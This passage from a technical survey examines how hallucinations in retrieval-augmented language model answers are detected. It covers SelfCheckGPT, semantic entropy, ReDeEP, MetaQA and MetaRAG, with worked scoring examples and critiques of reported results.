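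In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on RAG, each with two search methods and three retrieved passages per question. Averaged over four question sets, the calibration error ranged from 0.41 to 0.58. For comparison, a model that states 90% confidence in every answer and gets half of them right has an error of 0.40.

A badly calibrated score can still be useful if wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones, because a developer can then move the threshold. But the average AUROC in the same test was only 0.55 to 0.68. These results cover only small models because Liu and colleagues left out commercial models, which they could not have retrained for the later part of their study.

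### Sampling more answers

Consistency checks compare several answers from the model to the same prompt, rather than asking for its opinion of one answer. Content should recur across the answers if the model has learned it and vary if the model has invented it. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) explains this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model is likely to give "footballer" a high probability, because Messi appears often in its training text. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so the word will change from one run to the next.

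SelfCheckGPT turns this premise into a score for each sentence:

1. The model writes the answer to be checked, with random variation switched off.
2. It answers the same question N more times with random variation switched on. Manakul and colleagues used N = 20.
3. For each sentence of the original answer and each sample, a language model decides whether the sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and anything else as 0.5.
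4. The sentence's score is the average over the samples.

If x(i, n) is the result for sentence i and sample n,

score(i) = (x(i, 1) + x(i, 2) + … + x(i, N)) / N.

Suppose a model without any documents answers a question about a town library: "The library closes at 5 pm on Saturdays. Parking is free." Five invented samples would give these scores.

| Sample | Closes at 5 pm on Saturdays | Parking is free |
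|---|---|---|
| "It closes at 5 pm on Saturdays. Parking costs $2." | 0 | 1 |
| "On Saturdays it shuts at 5 pm." | 0 | 1 |
| "It is open until 5 pm on Saturdays, and parking is free." | 0 | 0 |
| "Saturday closing is at 5 pm. The car park is for staff only." | 0 | 1 |
| "It closes at 6 pm on Saturdays. You pay for parking." | 1 | 1 |
| Score | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The sentence about parking looks invented. The second sample counts against it even though that sample does not mention parking at all. Another version of SelfCheckGPT replaces the yes-or-no question with an entailment model, like those inside groundedness classifiers. It uses only the model's raw scores for contradiction, z_c, and entailment, z_e:

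P(contradiction) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_c) + exp(z_e)).

This formula leaves out the "neither" label, so a sample that omits a fact no longer counts automatically as evidence against it.

To score a whole answer, SelfCheckGPT averages over its sentences, which gives 0.5 here. As with classifiers, averaging can hide a single invented sentence.

Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 passages about people and other topics that GPT-3 had written in the style of Wikipedia. Human annotators labelled the 1,908 sentences and found 73% of them at least partly inaccurate. The yes-or-no version's passage scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the human scores, compared with 0.57 for the average probability of GPT-3's own words. Using four samples instead of 20 lowered the correlation only to 0.76 and takes much less computation. The passages average eight sentences, so checking one with 20 samples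 means generating 20 more passages and answering about 160 yes-or-no questions.

In the same experiment, Manakul and colleagues replaced the model's 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, and the correlation rose from 0.78 to 0.86. This matters for RAG because the trustworthy text was better evidence than the samples and took less computation to use.

### Grouping answers by meaning

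Semantic entropy gives a single score to a question according to how widely the model's answers spread over different meanings. Farquhar and colleagues compute it in three steps. The model first produces ten answers with random variation. An entailment check then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the light of the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together when the question asks for France's capital. The last step calculates the entropy over the groups, a measure of spread that is zero when every answer falls into one group:

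semantic entropy = −Σ over groups C of P(C) × ln P(C).

In the main version, P(C) is the sum of the probabilities the model gave to the answers in group C. A simpler "discrete" version uses the share of samples in group C instead, so it needs only the text of the answers. It performed about as well.

The following table applies the discrete version to two invented sets of ten answers about the library's closing time.

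| Meaning | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 pm | 9 | 4 |
| 6 pm | 1 | 3 |
| 5:30 pm | 0 | 2 |
| 1 pm | 0 | 1 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.33 | 1.28 |

For set A, the calculation is −(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.33. Ten answers with ten different meanings would score ln 10, or 2.30. Without the grouping step, ten different wordings of "5 pm" would also score 2.30, even though they all mean the same thing.

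Grouping can also go wrong. One question in the study was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and another gave only 1998. The entailment check put them in separate groups because a year does not imply a particular day, and the system flagged a correct answer.

Long answers need more preparation, because two biographies can differ just because they cover different parts of a life. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. For each question, they sampled three new answers and calculated the entropy over these answers and the original claim. They then averaged the entropies across each claim's questions.

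On short answers, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy without grouping. None of these tests involved retrieved text. Some of the datasets come with passages that contain the answers, but Farquhar and colleagues withheld them because the models would otherwise have made too few mistakes to study.

Generating ten answers per question also takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) reduces this computation by training a small classifier, or probe, on the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it uses to predict the next word. The probe estimates semantic entropy without any sampling. Because it is trained to predict entropy rather than whether the answer is true, it probably misses the same errors as semantic entropy.

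### Errors that repeat

Agreement between a model's sampled answers is evidence of knowledge only if its errors vary from sample to sample. Farquhar and colleagues restrict their method to what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a different one, KRAS G12D. Sampling easily exposes this kind of error because the answers disagree.

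Semantic entropy is not meant to detect errors that a model makes consistently, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception. If a model repeats a misconception in all ten samples, its semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be for a well-known fact. SelfCheckGPT can miss these errors too. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) gives a legal example in which most samples repeated ChatGPT's false answer and SelfCheckGPT gave it a hallucination score of only 0.1. The MetaQA method is meant to correct this failure.

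How much this matters depends on how many errors are stable. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that arbitrary errors are a main category, because semantic entropy beat a trained classifier that could in theory detect errors of every kind. This evidence is indirect, and the trained classifier, with an AUROC of 0.687, may just have been a weak detector. The models were from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may have a different mix of errors.

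Invented content can become more stable as an answer gets longer. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured semantic entropy on false claims in long answers from four Qwen3 models, again without retrieval. Entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on those that began a run. Chakrabarti attributes this to each new word depending on the text so far, so that after inventing something, the model continues from it fluently and with little uncertainty. The later claims also outnumbered the first ones, 10,900 to 2,858.

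That result suggests that a threshold set to catch the start of an invented passage will catch less of what follows. But it compares false claims only with one another, and how many a detector would miss also depends on the scores of true claims in the same answers.

### What retrieval does to agreement

In a RAG system, errors can also repeat because all the samples are normally generated from the same passages. Suppose the library's page lists the hours of two branches in neighbouring columns, and the model takes 4 pm from the wrong column. If the same misreading recurs in all ten samples, which it can, semantic entropy will be zero. The Gemini models' misreadings in the *VELD-QA* test are of this general kind.

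A false passage can have the same effect. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) planted a wrong name, date or number in a relevant passage, and about 60% of the answers that small models gave to those questions repeated it. Samples that all repeat a planted error agree perfectly, and a groundedness classifier would pass them too because they are faithful to the retrieved text. If the model instead misreads the passage, the text contradicts the answer, and a classifier may find the conflict.

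Agreement can therefore mean that the model knows the answer, that it has read the passages correctly, or only that the passages are persuasive. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) tests whether common measures of uncertainty can separate these cases. It compares the model's answers with and without documents, and sets out five axioms for how uncertainty should change between them. The axioms assume that the documents are true and do not contradict one another.

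| Answer after adding documents | What the documents do | Uncertainty should |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Support it | Fall |
| Unchanged | Contradict it | Rise |
| Changed | Contradict the old answer and support the new one | Fall |
| Changed | Support the old answer and contradict the new one | Rise |
| Unchanged | Have nothing to do with the question | Stay about the same |

Soudani and colleagues tested semantic entropy and six related measures with Llama 2 and Mistral, two older 7-billion-parameter models. None satisfied all five rules, mainly because uncertainty tended to fall whenever the prompt contained documents, regardless of what they said.

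One measure roughly counts the distinct meanings among ten sampled answers. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, it averaged 4.18 for Mistral without documents and 1.08 with either a relevant or an irrelevant document. For Llama 2, it averaged 4.25 without documents, 1.17 with a relevant document and 2.28 with an irrelevant one.

For Llama 2, the count hardly moved, from 2.27 to 2.22, on questions where the model kept its original answer despite an irrelevant document. The overall fall must therefore come from questions where the irrelevant document changed the answer and the new samples matched each other. Some of these new answers may have been harmless statements that the document was unhelpful, which would also match each other.

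The most worrying case is a right answer that becomes wrong once the model is given the documents. Uncertainty should rise there, but on PopQA, with passages from a standard keyword search, Llama 2's count fell from 2.59 to 1.45. The main test treats any wrong answer as contradicted by the documents, though some retrieved passages may not have addressed the question. When Soudani and colleagues repeated the analysis with an entailment model that read the documents, the measures still failed the same two rules about contradiction.

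Their remedy adds a groundedness classifier. It multiplies the uncertainty score by a correction:

corrected uncertainty = (1.20 − a) × uncertainty,

a = 0.05 × (similarity of the two answers) + 0.05 × (support for the answer given without documents) + 0.90 × (support for the answer given with documents).

The three quantities in brackets run from 0 to 1, so the multiplier ranges from 0.2 for a fully supported, unchanged answer to 1.2 for an unsupported one. Nine tenths of the correction's weight depends on whether the documents support the final answer, which is also what a classifier checks. With MiniCheck as the classifier and Llama 2 as the model, the correction raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.67 to 0.76 on one question set, from 0.73 to 0.80 on another and from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA. This improvement is good evidence that the samples lack information about whether the documents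 support the answer. It doesn't show how much the samples add to the classifier, because the comparison doesn't include MiniCheck alone.

The same influence can affect self-ratings. Liu and colleagues gave two models a correct passage and then added two unhelpful ones. Irrelevant passages raised the models' average stated confidence. When the added passages supported a wrong answer, confidence stayed about the same but calibration error rose by roughly a third. The researchers then trained models on about 2,000 examples to judge how useful each passage was before answering and stating their confidence. Calibration error improved by a reported 10.9% on questions like those in the training data and 8.0% on others, but a large part of the original error remained.

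Ansari and Agrahari (2026) report a more favourable result for perplexity in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*. Perplexity measures how improbable an answer's words are, on average, to a model that has read the question and the passages, and it needs no extra samples. They paired faithful answers with answers containing a small unsupported change, such as a different date, and matched the two groups by length. Perplexity separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91 across four models and two question sets. Semantic entropy did worse than perplexity in six of the eight combinations of model and question set.

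Perplexity works here because the passage makes the original date likely and the altered date unlikely. It fails when the passage does not contain the answer, because the model can then answer from memory, and words from memory can be highly probable without any support in the passage. When Ansari and Agrahari supplied only the top-ranked passage, the AUROC fell to 0.285 for one combination and 0.200 for another. An AUROC of 0.200 means that the unsupported answer had lower perplexity than the supported one in 80% of pairs.

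A second passage brought both figures back to about 0.75. The lowest figure is imprecise, since only seven of the 100 answers used to calculate it were supported, but the top of its confidence interval is 0.40, which is below chance. A third combination stayed between 0.62 and 0.66 with two, three or four passages.

The strong results also depend on artificial errors. On 875 human-labelled answers from RAGTruth, perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.584, and a score that combined it with three other features reached 0.643. An inserted date is almost bound to be improbable, whereas a natural hallucination was probable enough for some model to generate. Part of the drop may also be because the models that calculated perplexity had not written the RAGTruth answers.

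Soudani and colleagues asked whether uncertainty predicts that an answer is wrong, while Ansari and Agrahari asked whether it predicts that the retrieved passages do not support the answer, so their findings do not quite contradict each other. Both found that the meaning of a low uncertainty score depends on the retrieved text. A system that uses such a score therefore needs an independent way to judge whether the passages contain the answer.

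Another response is to give samples different passages. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (2025) presents a method called R2C, which varies the search queries, documents and reasoning steps, then measures how many of the final answers agree. If the wrong-column error depends on one page, a sample that draws on another page may avoid it. This should make agreement more informative, but it requires repeated searches as well as repeated answers. It cannot help if every available document contains the same mistake, or if the collection has only one page on the subject, which is common with company manuals and policies.

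### Reading the model's internals

Some detectors try to measure whether an answer came from the retrieved passages or from knowledge stored in the model. As a model processes the answer, ReDeEP uses attention, the weights that determine how strongly each earlier word influences the next, to estimate how much the answer draws on the passages. It also compares the word predictions at an intermediate layer with those at the final layer, and treats a large change as a sign that the model is using stored knowledge. An answer looks risky if it relies little on the passages and heavily on stored knowledge. LUMINA, a later detector for RAG, also uses signals of context use and stored knowledge. *SEReDeEP* (2025) adds semantic entropy to ReDeEP's approach and draws on the idea of probes, which avoid repeated sampling.

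These methods need the attention weights and layer outputs, which companies that sell access to a model usually do not provide. An open model can read the finished answer instead, but its internal signals describe its own processing, not that of the model that wrote the answer. In Chen and colleagues' tests on RAGTruth, ReDeEP with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an AUROC of 0.798 on that model's own answers and 0.727 on answers from all six models in the collection. With the 7-billion-parameter version, the AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.747 to 0.737. Manakul and colleagues found a much larger drop for plain word probabilities, whose correlation with human scores fell from 0.57 to 0.22 when Llama 30B stood in for GPT-3.

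ReDeEP also did worse on longer documents. With the 7-billion-parameter model, its F1 fell from 0.630 on RAGTruth to 0.535 on TRIVIA+, and its AUROC fell from 0.737 to 0.593. An F1 of 0.535 is barely better than flagging every answer, which would score about 0.52 if the test portion has the same 35% share of unfaithful answers as TRIVIA+ as a whole.

Memory limits cause part of the fall. The attention weights link every word to every earlier word, so storing them takes roughly four times as much memory when the text doubles. On a graphics card with 95 GB, 14% of the TRIVIA+ answers were too long to process with the 7-billion-parameter model and 22% with the larger one. Chen and colleagues gave these answers a neutral score of 0.5, which moves the results closer to chance. An implementation that uses less memory might recover some of that loss.

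Another problem is that classifiers trained on attention patterns may learn something other than faithfulness. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026) compares a detector that uses attention to the full input context with one that uses only attention to the retrieved passages. The full-context detector had a higher AUROC, but it might have learned, for example, that questions about finance tend to get wrong answers. That would raise its score even if it never checked answers against the passages. The paper therefore recommends the detector restricted to retrieved passages.

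## How does MetaQA work, and what changes when it is given the retrieved text?

MetaQA, a method by Yang and colleagues based on an idea from software testing, rewords a model's answer or reverses its meaning, then asks the model whether each new version is true. It is meant to catch errors that the model makes every time, which asking the same question again does not expose.

### Metamorphic relations

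In software testing, a metamorphic relation is a rule for how a program's output should respond to a change in its input. Testers often don't know the correct output, but they can still find errors by checking such a rule. For example, an image classifier should give a photograph the same label before and after rotation, so if the two labels differ, at least one is wrong.

MetaQA uses two relations: if an answer is true, a restatement of it is also true, and its negation is false. A model's responses are inconsistent if it accepts both the answer and its negation, or rejects both.

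*Detecting and Reducing the Factual Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents DrHall, a detector that instead makes the model answer again in a different way, such as by reasoning step by step or using another language. The theory is that false answers are more likely to change than true ones. DrHall can also correct an answer by taking a vote among the different answers.

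### From an answer to a score

MetaQA has four steps:

1. The model answers the question in a short, complete sentence, because long answers are harder to reword and check.
2. The same model writes several restatements and several opposites of the answer. In the prompt's example, the answer is that baseball is the most popular sport in Japan. One restatement is that the sport with the highest popularity in Japan is baseball, and one opposite is that baseball is not Japan's most popular sport.
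3. The model judges each variant separately, so that one verdict does not influence the next. It replies "Yes", "No" or "Not Sure".
4. MetaQA converts each verdict into a penalty, averages the penalties, and flags the answer if the average is at least 0.5.

| Verdict | Penalty for a restatement | Penalty for an opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Not Sure | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No | 1 | 0 |

Yang and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a common myth. When asked what percentage of the brain a human typically uses, the model answers about 10%, although people use virtually all of it. SelfCheckGPT gives this answer a score of only 0.2 because most of its samples repeat the myth, while MetaQA judges the answer less favourably.

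| Variants | Verdicts | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Restatements | No, No, No, No | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 |
| Opposites | Yes, No, Yes, Yes, Not Sure | 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5 |

The nine penalties add up to 7.5, and dividing by nine gives a score of 0.83. Yang and colleagues print 0.75, which is 7.5 divided by ten. Either their table omits a tenth verdict that carried no penalty, or they divided by the wrong number. MetaQA flags the answer at a threshold of 0.5 with either score. But Yang and colleagues also use the example to show that MetaQA would miss the error at a threshold of 0.8, and with a score of 0.83 it would catch it.

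One of the opposites, "90% of their brains are typically unused by humans", is faulty because it repeats the myth instead of contradicting it. Yang and colleagues call this a double negation. The model rejected the statement, but MetaQA had classified it as an opposite, so the rejection carried no penalty. If MetaQA had classified it as a restatement, the rejection would have added a full point and raised the score to 0.94.

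The same fault raises the score of a correct answer, which should stay low. A faulty opposite of a true statement is still true, so the model marks it as true and MetaQA adds a full penalty. If a correct answer had five restatements and five opposites, and all five opposites were faulty, it would score 0.5 and MetaQA would flag it. The prompt warns against double negations, but some still occur.

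MetaQA depends on the model rejecting a false claim when asked about it directly, even if it made that claim when answering. In the brain example, the model wrote that people use 10% of their brains, then rejected all four restatements of that claim. If it had accepted the myth in every wording and rejected every opposite, the score would have been 0 and MetaQA would have missed the error. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, identifies this as a weakness shared by methods that look for inconsistent meaning, including SelfCheckGPT, DrHall and MetaQA.

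### How many errors MetaQA finds

Yang and colleagues tested MetaQA on 1,582 questions without retrieved text. Of these, 817 came from TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. They had added missing or updated answers to 238 of the TruthfulQA questions and renamed the set TruthfulQA-Enhanced. Another 610 questions came from HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, and 155 from FreshQA, which tests current knowledge and false premises. Four models answered the questions, and MetaQA was compared only with SelfCheckGPT. The next table gives the averages over the three question sets at a threshold of 0.5.

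| Model | MetaQA precision | MetaQA recall | SelfCheckGPT precision | SelfCheckGPT recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.699 | 0.504 | 0.625 | 0.306 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.615 | 0.686 | 0.654 | 0.377 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.717 | 0.432 | 0.584 | 0.376 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.615 | 0.328 | 0.521 | 0.147 |

With GPT-4o, MetaQA's average F1 was 0.584, compared with 0.403 for SelfCheckGPT. MetaQA still missed about half of the false answers. On TruthfulQA-Enhanced, where 18% of GPT-4o's answers were false, the published rates imply that it caught just under 70 of about 150 false answers and wrongly flagged about 25 of 670 correct ones.

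Yang and colleagues write that MetaQA was better on every measure with every model, but their averages show lower precision with GPT-3.5. The Llama 3 figures are also uncertain, because the precision of 0.712 and recall of 0.259 on HotpotQA give an F1 of 0.38, not the reported 0.567.

The comparison may also have put SelfCheckGPT at a disadvantage. Yang and colleagues report using a temperature (the setting that controls random variation) of 0.1 for all models in all experiments, which would make SelfCheckGPT's samples nearly identical. They also report that SelfCheckGPT worked best at a temperature of 0.5, so it is unclear which setting produced the published scores. The threshold seems to matter less, since MetaQA had a higher F1 than SelfCheckGPT at thresholds from 0.2 to 0.7.

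Asking the model once whether its answer was true would have been a more useful baseline. In the brain example, the first restatement would have exposed the error. GPT-3.5's performance improved with more variants, though by diminishing amounts, and Yang and colleagues recommend ten as a compromise between performance and cost. This suggests that repeated questions help, but it doesn't show how much of that performance a single direct question would achieve.

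MetaQA's extra questions raise token use roughly 15-fold. GPT-4o used about 104 tokens on average for an answer alone, 1,586 with MetaQA, and 1,888 with SelfCheckGPT.

MetaQA did much worse on a harder kind of statement, language models' explanations of their fixes to faulty programs. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1,756 of these explanations. Its balanced accuracy on the output of three repair systems was 0.49, 0.57 and 0.50, where guessing gives 0.50. SelfCheckGPT scored 0.53 or 0.54 on each.

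Nguyen Tung and colleagues argue that rewording an explanation tends to preserve its mistake. Their method, MetaReJ, changes the faulty program instead. Some of the new programs keep the original bug and others have a different one. The model explains how to fix each new program, then judges whether that explanation also applies to the original program. It should accept explanations for the same bug and reject the others.

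This raised balanced accuracy to between 0.70 and 0.75 and used about twice as many tokens as MetaQA. Both kinds of program were necessary, since balanced accuracy fell to between 0.52 and 0.57 with only same-bug programs and to between 0.50 and 0.64 with only different-bug programs. The most common reason for a missed error was that the model kept generating justifications for its wrong reasoning, so changing the input reduced repeated errors but did not eliminate them.

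### Adding the retrieved text

The original MetaQA is a poor fit for RAG because it is designed to detect false statements rather than ones unfaithful to the retrieved text, and the model checks the variants without seeing any documents. It would probably miss the claim about aspirin and heart attacks, which is true but unsupported.

MetaQA can also flag a faithful answer when the model lacks the knowledge to check it. Suppose a RAG system correctly reads a small library's closing time from its website. Without that page, the model can't know the closing time, so it should judge every restatement and every opposite "Not Sure". The score is then 0.5, and MetaQA flags the correct answer. "Not Sure" was rare in the tests by Yang and colleagues, but those questions were about public knowledge, not a company's private documents.

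The obvious remedy is to show the verifier the retrieved passages. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *RT4CHART* when testing their own detector. They kept MetaQA's prompts for writing variants but had the model judge each variant against the retrieved passages. They used two relabelled versions of RAGTruth because the original labels had missed many hallucinations.

| Test set | Answers | Precision | Recall |
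|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth++ | 408 | 0.941 | 0.216 |
| RAGTruth-Enhance | 2,675 | 0.853 | 0.102 |

The adapted MetaQA was usually right when it flagged an answer, but it missed 78% of the hallucinated answers in the first set and 90% in the second.

One likely reason is that it varied whole answers. Suppose an answer correctly gives the library's Saturday and Sunday hours, then adds that parking is free, which is not in the retrieved pages. The verifier should label a restatement of the whole answer uncertain or false, for a penalty of 0.5 or 1. It should also label the opposite of the whole answer false, because the pages contradict most of it, and that carries no penalty. The average is therefore 0.25 or 0.5, so the answer reaches the threshold only if the verifier labels the restatements false rather than uncertain.

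### How MetaRAG scores an answer

MetaRAG, the detector by Sok and colleagues, avoids this dilution by checking each claim separately. It has no connection with the system of the same name in *Metacognitive Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024), which has a model monitor and revise its own reasoning. The detector works as follows:

1. A model splits the answer into claims, which Sok and colleagues call factoids. The prompt tells it to keep false statements and not to correct or interpret anything.
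2. For each factoid, a model writes N restatements and N opposites. An opposite must contradict the factoid without adding information. For the factoid that Einstein was born in Germany, "Einstein was not born in Germany" is acceptable, but "Einstein was born in Austria" is not.
3. A verifier model receives each variant together with the retrieved passages, which the prompt describes as the ground truth. It answers "Yes" if the passages support the variant, "No" if they contradict it and "Not Sure" if they do not settle the matter.
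4. MetaRAG applies the same penalties as MetaQA and averages them for each factoid. The answer takes the score of its worst factoid, as in the claim-by-claim classifiers.

If p(i, j) is the penalty for variant j of factoid i,

answer score = max over factoids i of (p(i, 1) + p(i, 2) + … + p(i, 2N)) / 2N.

The following invented verdicts show the calculation for the library answer, with N = 2.

| Factoid | Two restatements | Two opposites | Score |
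|---|---|---|---|
| The library closes at 5 pm on Saturdays. | Yes, Yes | No, No | 0 |
| The library is closed on Sundays. | Yes, Yes | No, No | 0 |
| Parking at the library is free. | Not Sure, Not Sure | Not Sure, Not Sure | 0.5 |

The answer's score is therefore 0.5.

Checking every variant of every factoid takes many model calls. For M factoids, MetaRAG needs one call to split the answer, 2M calls to write the variants and 2NM calls to verify them:

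number of calls = 1 + 2M + 2NM.

Checking an answer with five factoids takes 1 + 10 + 20 = 31 calls with two variants of each kind, and 61 calls with five. Each verification call also includes the retrieved passages, which had a median length of 572 tokens in the test by Sok and colleagues. At that length, twenty verification calls process more than 11,000 tokens of passages alone.

Sok and colleagues report an average of 29,000 to 37,000 tokens per run (apparently one answer) with two variants of each kind, and 74,000 to 90,000 with five. Because many calls run in parallel, the average delay was only about 2 to 8 seconds.

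### When the passages do not mention a claim

The parking claim scores exactly 0.5 because the passages do not mention it. When passages do not mention a claim, they do not mention its opposite either, so the correct verdict on every variant is "Not Sure". Each "Not Sure" carries a penalty of 0.5, so the average is 0.5 however many variants MetaRAG writes.

A verifier can produce the same score by answering "No" whenever the retrieved text doesn't address a claim. It rejects both the restatements, for a penalty of 1 each, and the opposites, for a penalty of 0 each, which again averages 0.5. Any verifier that gives the same verdict to a claim and its opposite produces a score of 0.5.

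Whether MetaRAG flags the answer therefore depends on how the threshold rule treats a tie, and Sok and colleagues give two versions of the rule. In their description of the scoring, MetaRAG flags an answer whose score "exceeds" the threshold, for example 0.5. In their section on deployment, it flags an answer whose score is at least the threshold. MetaRAG would flag the library answer only under the second rule.

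Most of the hallucinations in RAGTruth were of this kind, so a developer who flags only scores above 0.5 could miss many of them, even if the verifier judged every variant correctly.

Sok and colleagues invent an example in which a chatbot says that LGBTQ+ refugees automatically receive protection in a certain country, but the retrieved legal text contains no evidence of this. The score is 0.5, which they place "at the decision boundary". They propose a lower threshold for sensitive topics but have not tested it.

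Real verdicts are less regular, so small errors can decide these cases. If the verifier returns "No" for one of the two parking restatements, the score rises to 0.625 and MetaRAG flags the answer under both rules. If it returns "No" for one of the opposites instead, the score falls to 0.375 and the answer passes under both rules. Either "No" would be wrong, since the pages do not give a price.

A developer could avoid the tie by using "at least 0.5" or by setting the threshold slightly lower. With a threshold of 0.4, for example, a fully supported claim would still pass after one wrong verdict out of four, because its score would be 0.25.

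### The MetaRAG experiment

Sok and colleagues tested MetaRAG on answers drawn from 23 internal documents at Forvia, a car-parts manufacturer. The documents included policy manuals, procedures and reports, and the system retrieved up to three passages per question. The test set had 67 answers, 31 of them hallucinated.

A language model first labelled each answer, and human annotators then assigned the final labels, so the model's labels may have influenced theirs. The researchers had also edited some answers to add or remove unsupported details and make the two classes more even. Inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, as they were for the perplexity measure in the previous section.

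The researchers compared 26 configurations, which differed in the models used for each step, the number of variants and the temperature. F1 ranged from 0.819 to 0.939. The configuration with the highest F1 used GPT-4.1-mini to split answers, GPT-4.1 to write two variants of each kind, and a group of four models to verify the variants. It caught all 31 hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged four of the 36 good ones. Its recall was 1.000 and its precision 0.885 according to the full results, though one table in the published version swaps the two figures.

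These rates are imprecise because they come from so few answers. The 95% confidence interval for recall, based on catching 31 out of 31, extends down to 89%. The interval for the false-alarm rate, based on four false alarms out of 36, runs from about 4% to 25%. If 5% of answers were hallucinated, the observed recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 32%.

Sok and colleagues compared all 26 configurations on the same 67 answers they used for the final scores, so part of the winner's lead may be due to chance. When they reran the winning configuration five times, its average F1 fell to 0.911. Three other leading configurations averaged between 0.935 and 0.940, so an average F1 near 0.94 is repeatable on these answers. It may not hold for other answers, because every rerun used the same 67.

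The full results suggest that extra variants mainly reduce false alarms. Averaged over the configurations, precision rose from 0.80 with two variants of each kind to 0.89 with five, while recall fell from 0.95 to 0.90. This fits the scoring rule, because a supported claim reaches a score of 0.5 after two completely wrong verdicts out of four with two variants of each kind, but needs five out of ten with five. The two groups also used somewhat different mixes of models, so the number of variants may not explain the whole difference.

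Sok and colleagues tested no other detector on the Forvia answers. They discuss SelfCheckGPT and MetaQA but did not run either, and they did not test a trained classifier or a single direct question to the verifier. They keep the dataset private, so other researchers cannot run these comparisons on it.

### Self-check or groundedness check?

MetaRAG takes its variants and penalties from MetaQA, but it is closer to a groundedness check. It tests whether the retrieved passages support a statement, whereas MetaQA relies on the model's own knowledge to judge whether the statement is true. In MetaRAG, a different model from the one that wrote the answer can do the checking. In the terms used earlier, MetaRAG's verifier is an LLM judge acting as a classifier.

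A self-check, by contrast, aims to catch a model contradicting itself, so the choice of verifier is part of the method. When Nguyen Tung and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 as MetaReJ's verifier instead of the model being checked, balanced accuracy fell on all three repair systems, with the largest drop from 0.75 to 0.68. MetaRAG has no such reason to prefer the model that wrote the answer, and using it may even be a disadvantage, because it could misread the same passage in the same way twice.

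The case for calling MetaRAG a consistency check rests on the opposites. A verifier that says "Yes" to both a claim and its negation has contradicted itself, and the score of 0.5 records this. But the inconsistency belongs to the verifier, and says little about the model that wrote the answer. If the verifier is consistent, the variants add nothing to a single question about the original claim:

| The passages | Verdict on the claim | Penalty for that verdict | MetaRAG score |
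|---|---|---|---|
| Support the claim | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Do not settle it | Not Sure | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Contradict the claim | No | 1 | 1 |

The extra questions can therefore help only by averaging out the verifier's mistakes. That may be worthwhile if the verifier is weak or biased toward "Yes". A strong verifier makes fewer mistakes, so it might be better to use the same resources to ask a better model one question. Comparing MetaRAG with one direct verdict per factoid would show whether the extra questions are worthwhile.

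The closest available evidence favours the direct question. On RAGTruth++, Yu and colleagues got an F1 of 0.727 from a single prompt that asked GPT-4o mini to find the unsupported parts of an answer, compared with 0.352 from the adapted MetaQA. The adapted MetaQA varied whole answers without splitting them into claims, so this is not a test of MetaRAG. The result does show that adding variants doesn't guarantee better detection.

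Like other groundedness checks, MetaRAG passes a false answer if the passages support it, and gives it a score of 0. MetaQA could in principle catch this error, but only if the model had already learned the right answer.

Metamorphic relations can also test the RAG system itself. In *When Knowledge Changes*, Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026) do this by changing the system's documents. An irrelevant change should leave the answer the same, a changed fact should change the answer, and removing the evidence should make the system decline to answer. They contrast this approach with MetaRAG, which checks whether the evidence supports an existing answer.

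The researchers applied 28,500 changes across five question sets, using GPT-5-mini to write the answers. Between 4.9% and 10.2% of the results broke the expected relation, depending on the question set and on whether the change came before or after retrieval. In one case, the system correctly answered that a runner's main obstacle in training was a minor ankle sprain. When the software split the same documents into passages at different points, the system answered that the obstacle was balancing training with a full-time job.

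A groundedness check might have passed both answers, since the second also came from the documents. But Kim and colleagues began with questions that the system had answered correctly, and they had to rerun the system after every change. Their method is therefore better suited to finding weaknesses before a system goes into use than to checking each answer while a user waits.

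## Which kind of check finds more errors when both are tested on the same answers?

When tested on the same answers, checks that read the retrieved text have usually separated good answers from bad ones better than checks that compare sampled answers. The advantage is large when the errors are unsupported additions but can disappear when they are wrong facts. Few studies test both kinds of check, and in some of them the self-check used a model that had not written the answers.

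### A classifier, a judge and SelfCheckGPT

Chen and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, on four collections of questions with passages. Half of HaluEval consists of wrong answers that GPT-3.5 wrote on request. The errors arose naturally in the other three collections: the question-answering part of RAGTruth, a 100-question set called Dolly, and TRIVIA+.

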